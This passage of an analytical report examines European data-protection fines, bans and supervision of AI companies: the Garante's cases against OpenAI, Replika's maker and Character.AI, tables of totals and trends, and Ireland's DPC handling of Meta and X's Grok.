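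The age checks were also faulty. The company told the Garante that its sign-up page refused users in the European Economic Area who gave an age under 16. But when the Garante tested the page in April 2025 with a prospective Italian user who declared an age of 15, it let the user register. Mancino (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele*, treats the test as proof of how easily children can get past a check that relies on their word, although the test user never claimed to be old enough.

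The Garante credited Character Technologies with some improvements during the investigation but ordered more. According to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* (2026), the company had to improve its age checks, make its cooling-off period work and set minors' accounts to private by default. It had 120 days to tell the Garante what it had done.

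Punto Informatico's *Character.AI non protegge i minori, una multa dal Garante* (2026) calls the €158,000 fine rather trifling for a company with such ambitions. It is 0.8% of the fixed ceiling of €20 million, and Luka's fine was more than 30 times as large. Character.AI's size may explain much of why the fine was so low, although press reports of the decision don't give its turnover. For a breach of medium seriousness by a company with a turnover of €10–50 million, the Board's guidelines set a starting amount of about €30,000 to €400,000, and a fine of €158,000 would be unremarkable in that range.

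### How the grounds compare

| Ground | OpenAI | Luka | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Not shown to have been chosen before training | Not identified by February 2023 | Not among the breaches |
| Information to people | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Age checks | None until the ban | None until the block; later ones deficient | In place but faulty |
| Other | Unreported data breach; disobeyed order | None announced | Late impact assessment; late EU representative |

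All three cases involved poor information and weak protection of children, but the Garante applied different parts of Article 25 to the second problem. It fined OpenAI under the first paragraph, which covers safeguards in a product's design. The EDPB's notice *AI* records that Luka breached the same paragraph. For Character.AI, the Garante cited the second paragraph, on protective default settings, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* (2026). This matches its order to make minors' accounts private unless they choose otherwise.

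The Garante also became stricter about age checks. In 2023 it let ChatGPT return to Italy with an age gate that relied on users' stated age, on condition that OpenAI later add a stronger check. Mancino reports that by the time of the Character.AI decision, the Garante no longer considered a stated date of birth sufficient.

The three fines leave open whether a company may train a chatbot on people's data without their consent. The Garante faulted OpenAI and Luka for failing to establish a legal basis in time, and it left the lawfulness of Replika's training to the separate inquiry.

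## What the fines add up to and how enforcement has changed

The table lists European data-protection fines on companies whose main business is AI, where the fine concerns that business.

| Company | Country | Date | Amount | Main ground | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Face database without a legal basis | Stands; unpaid |
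| Clearview AI | United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | The same | Under appeal |
| Clearview AI | Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | The same | Stands; unpaid |
| Clearview AI | France | October 2022 | €20 million | The same | Stands; unpaid |
| Clearview AI | France | April 2023 | €5.2 million (penalty) | Failure to show that it had obeyed the 2022 order | No payment reported |
| Clearview AI | Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Face database without a legal basis | Stands; unpaid |
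| OpenAI | Italy | November 2024 | €15 million | Poor information and no proven legal basis for training | Annulled in March 2026 |
| Luka (Replika) | Italy | April 2025 | €5 million | No legal basis identified, poor information, no age check | Under appeal |
| Character.AI | Italy | July 2026 | €158,000 | Poor information, faulty age checks | No payment reported |

This rule excludes organisations that merely use AI, such as the Swedish police, and companies like Meta and Google that earn most of their money from advertising. It would also exclude a fine on an AI company for something unrelated, such as mishandling staff files. Authorities do not publish every decision, so a small fine could be missing.

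One Italian case from 2026 does not belong in the table, though it resembles those that do. Myndoor, a start-up near Milan, sells a plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams that analyses a worker's messages to estimate the worker's stress. Workers choose whether to use it. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), an employer that bought the service could ask for a weekly report on its staff's overall stress if at least ten of them were using the plug-in. Only one company had received such a report.

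The Garante objected to the reports. Italian law forbids employers to collect information about staff that is irrelevant to their work, which in the Garante's view includes their emotional state. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work. But the Garante closed the case without establishing a violation, as Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026) records, and issued a warning about what might happen if employers used the reports. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026) confirms that the warning carries no financial penalty.

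### The totals

| | € million |
|---|---|
| Clearview AI: Italy, Greece and France (3 × 20) plus the Netherlands (30.5) | 90.5 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Luka | 5 |
| Character.AI | 0.158 |
| **All fines imposed in euros** | **110.658** |
| Less the annulled OpenAI fine | −15 |
| **Fines in euros that have not been annulled** | **95.658** |
| *Separately:* British fine on Clearview, converted from pounds | about 9 |
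| *Separately:* French penalty on Clearview for disobeying the order | 5.2 |

Including the last two items, the total imposed is about €125 million. This excludes the further €5.1 million that the Dutch authority threatened if Clearview kept breaking the law.

Clearview accounts for 82% of the value of fines imposed in euros and nearly 95% of the value of those that no court has annulled. The other companies' remaining fines total €5.158 million, and Luka is contesting almost all of that in court. Character.AI's €158,000 fine is the only one on a chatbot company that has not been overturned and, as far as is publicly known, has not been challenged in court.

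No company is known to have paid any of these fines. Clearview has paid none of its four EU fines, according to Surfshark's *Tech companies hit by $3.5B AI-related fines* (2026), and the ICO cannot yet collect the British one. OpenAI no longer owes its fine.

Neither Luka nor Character.AI is publicly known to have paid, but authorities do not routinely announce payments, so one of them may have. Italian rules let a company settle by paying half its fine, so Character.AI could have closed its case for €79,000. Even if both companies had paid in full, the authorities would have collected less than 5% of the total fines they imposed in euros.

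### Why other counts are much higher

Surfshark, a cybersecurity company, counted more than $3.5 billion (over €3 billion) in AI-related penalties against seven technology companies between 2022 and June 2026. The total covers ten cases, including court settlements and penalties from outside Europe.

| Company | Amount | Type of penalty | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5 billion | US settlement | Training on pirated books |
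| Meta | $1.4 billion | Settlement with the state of Texas | Facial recognition without consent |
| Google | $291 million | French fine | Use of news publishers' content |
| Apple | $250 million | US settlement | Overstating what its AI could do |
| Clearview AI | $105 million | Four EU data-protection fines | Face database |
| Amazon | $25 million | US government case | Keeping children's recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant |
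| OpenAI | $17 million | Italian data-protection fine, since annulled | ChatGPT |

The American cases make up almost 90% of the total. European data-protection fines come to $122 million, or about 3%. Google's French fine came from the competition authority and concerned publishers' rights, so it is not a data-protection fine.

Some news reports did not make these distinctions. Rzeczpospolita's headline, *Ponad 13 mld zł kar za rozwój AI w Europie* (2026), presents the whole sum, more than 13 billion zloty, as penalties for developing AI in Europe. The Lithuanian news site 15min's *Technologijų milžinėms skirta per 3 mlrd. eurų vertės nuobaudų už DI pažeidimus* reports that the seven companies had lost over €3 billion, although Clearview had paid nothing and OpenAI no longer owed its fine.

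Surfshark's count also has gaps. It omits the British fine, the French penalty and the fine on Luka, which was more than a year old by then. Luka might be missing because Surfshark limited its study to "major technology companies", but the count includes Clearview, which is hardly one either.

The Garante's €805 million fine on Meta in November 2026 would have a much larger effect on the total. The fine concerns a feature of the Facebook app for Android that suggests photos and videos from the user's phone to post. Sky TG24's *Garante* (2026) reports that the app made a single, vague request for gallery access to cover several features, and turned the suggestions on by default. About 20 million people in Italy use Facebook on Android.

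The case did not cover whether Meta uses the photos to train AI, which the company denies. The Garante reserved the right to look separately at a newer feature launched in 2026 that processes photos from the gallery on Meta's servers. Meta's main business is advertising and the fine was not about AI, so the fine meets neither part of the counting rule. Including it would make the total more than eight times as large.

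The Garante fined Meta under Article 122 of Italy's Privacy Code, which protects information stored on a person's device, so this fine was not based on the GDPR's rules about legal basis either. Article 122 implements a separate EU directive that has no one-stop-shop rule, which probably explains why Italy could fine a company whose lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

Fines on large technology companies are often far bigger than any on an AI company. In September 2026 Ireland's DPC fined Google €403 million over location data, more than three and a half times the total of all the AI fines in euros. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the DPC's fines at €4.04 billion from May 2018 to the end of 2025. The DPC issued none of the fines in the table, even though it regulates many of the largest technology companies.

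### The trend by year

| Year | Fines | Companies fined | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | €60 million, plus the British fine |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | None, apart from the French penalty |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | €45.5 million |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | €5 million |
| 2026, to early December | 1 | 1 | €158,000 |

The amounts fall steeply after 2024, but eight fines on four companies are too few to establish a trend. All four fines in 2022 concerned the same database. Regulators fined one or two companies a year, except in 2023. The Garante has issued every fine since the Dutch one, so a change in its priorities or staffing could alter the figures for all of Europe.

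The amounts also depend heavily on who was fined, and the three €20 million fines on Clearview predate the guidelines on reductions for small companies. Cross-Border Data Forum questioned whether OpenAI's €15 million fine was proportionate when Clearview had been fined €20 million for its mass collection of faces. The comparison is a bit misleading because OpenAI was a much larger company. One fine on a large AI company could easily reverse the decline.

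Fines also come long after the conduct. The Garante took about 19 months to decide OpenAI's case, 26 months for Luka's and 20 months for Character.AI's. The last two fines therefore come from investigations it opened in 2023 and 2024, and the table does not yet show how regulators will treat most AI products released since.

European regulators still issue large data-protection fines overall. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026) found that total GDPR fines had stopped falling after a decline the year before. Nine of the ten largest since 2018 were against big technology companies. But much of the money comes from a few cases. Ireland imposed €530.77 million in fines in 2025, and €530 million of that was one fine on TikTok over data transfers to China.

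Another law firm, Slaughter and May, expects AI fines to focus on leading technology companies, developers of the most advanced AI, and uses that do people real harm (*To enforce or not*, 2026). So far, only the OpenAI fine clearly involves a developer of the most advanced AI, and it was overturned.

### Large fines also fail in court

Like OpenAI, Amazon won in court in March 2026, in a case that did not concern AI. Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled a €746 million fine that the country's data-protection authority had imposed on the company in 2021 over targeted advertising. The fine was nearly seven times the total of the AI fines in euros.

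According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Luxembourg court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the authority had not properly assessed the company's fault or whether the fine was proportionate. The authority can reconsider the case. The Rome ruling, by contrast, was based only on whether the Garante still had the power to decide.

The Amazon judgment is probably the more useful warning for authorities drafting fines against AI companies, because every fine requires fault and must be proportionate. Few companies will open a European office halfway through an investigation.

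Some court rulings have favoured the companies, but in 2026 Italy's Court of Cassation, the country's highest ordinary court, made some challenges to the Garante's fines harder.

### Bans and undertakings

A regulator can restrict a chatbot company without fining it. On 30 January 2025 the Garante barred the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek from using the data of people in Italy. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026.

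The Garante also issued a provisional ban against the British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app that turns photographs of people into fake nudes, according to a summary of the regulator's work in 2025 (Garante, 2026). A ban has an advantage over a fine on a distant company because the regulator does not have to collect any money. But it works only if the company wants to serve people in the country, or if others, such as app stores, help to block it. An order to stop had little effect on Clearview, which had no Italian customers.

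Ireland has relied more on negotiation. After talks with the DPC, Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause its plan to train language models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in response that December. Meta resumed its plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, steps to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on what the model produces.

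The safeguards improved, but Meta still trains on people's public posts unless they object, which was the most disputed part of its original proposal. Cross-Border Data Forum writes that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to that proposal, which seems to overstate the change somewhat.

The DPC was more forceful with X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before. X agreed to stop using posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent. The commitment did not settle whether X could train on other posts.

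### Ireland's supervision of AI companies

Most of the AI work done by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is less visible. The DPC (2026) reported that between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and DeepSeek, on about 180 AI products and services. Most of these contacts ended in recommendations. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan said in a talk that AI now takes up a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies (reported by Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). Generative AI makes up 79% of that share.

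The DPC's full account, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. A company shows the regulator its plans and risk assessments, ideally before it starts using anyone's data, and the regulator recommends changes. This can prevent a breach that the regulator would otherwise fine two years later.

The DPC reports significant improvements in companies' legal bases, transparency, data minimisation and protection of children. That may well be true, but the DPC is assessing its own work. The count of 180 products measures how much work the DPC did, but not how many products its advice improved.

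### Whether enforcement has faded

The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that formal enforcement has faded. In 2023, authorities in Italy, Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations into ChatGPT, and the European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce. Three years later, they had produced only one final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and a court had annulled it. Authorities kept publishing guidance on scraping and training, but companies still have no court ruling on whether training on scraped personal data is lawful.

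The article exaggerates in calling the OpenAI decision the only final one in Europe on the period when generative AI reached the public. The Garante's fine on Luka also concerned a generative chatbot, Replika, as it was in February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old. The fine on Character.AI came after the article was published. Still, these two fines are small, and neither settled the question of training.

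The same article also gives the best evidence for the opposite view, that regulators got companies to change their products without lasting fines. OpenAI, for instance, changed ChatGPT within weeks of the Italian ban. According to the article, the wider investigations also helped push OpenAI and others to set up in Europe. That worked against the regulators who were already investigating, because Italy lost the case as a result of OpenAI's Irish office.

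Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) suggests that the rules may also affect companies without fines, by leading them to release language models later in Europe. A delay does not necessarily make the models safer.

The second view is persuasive about particular products. But OpenAI changed ChatGPT after a formal order had shut it out of Italy, and X gave its undertaking after the DPC took it to court. These cases are better evidence for bans and court action than for informal advice. Meta's pause is the strongest example of talks working without either, though Meta knew that the DPC could fine it.

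Settling a case through an undertaking does not rule out later inquiries, as the Grok case shows. In April 2025, seven months after the court case ended, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In February 2026 it opened another, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with the chatbot. Unlike supervision, either inquiry can end in a fine.
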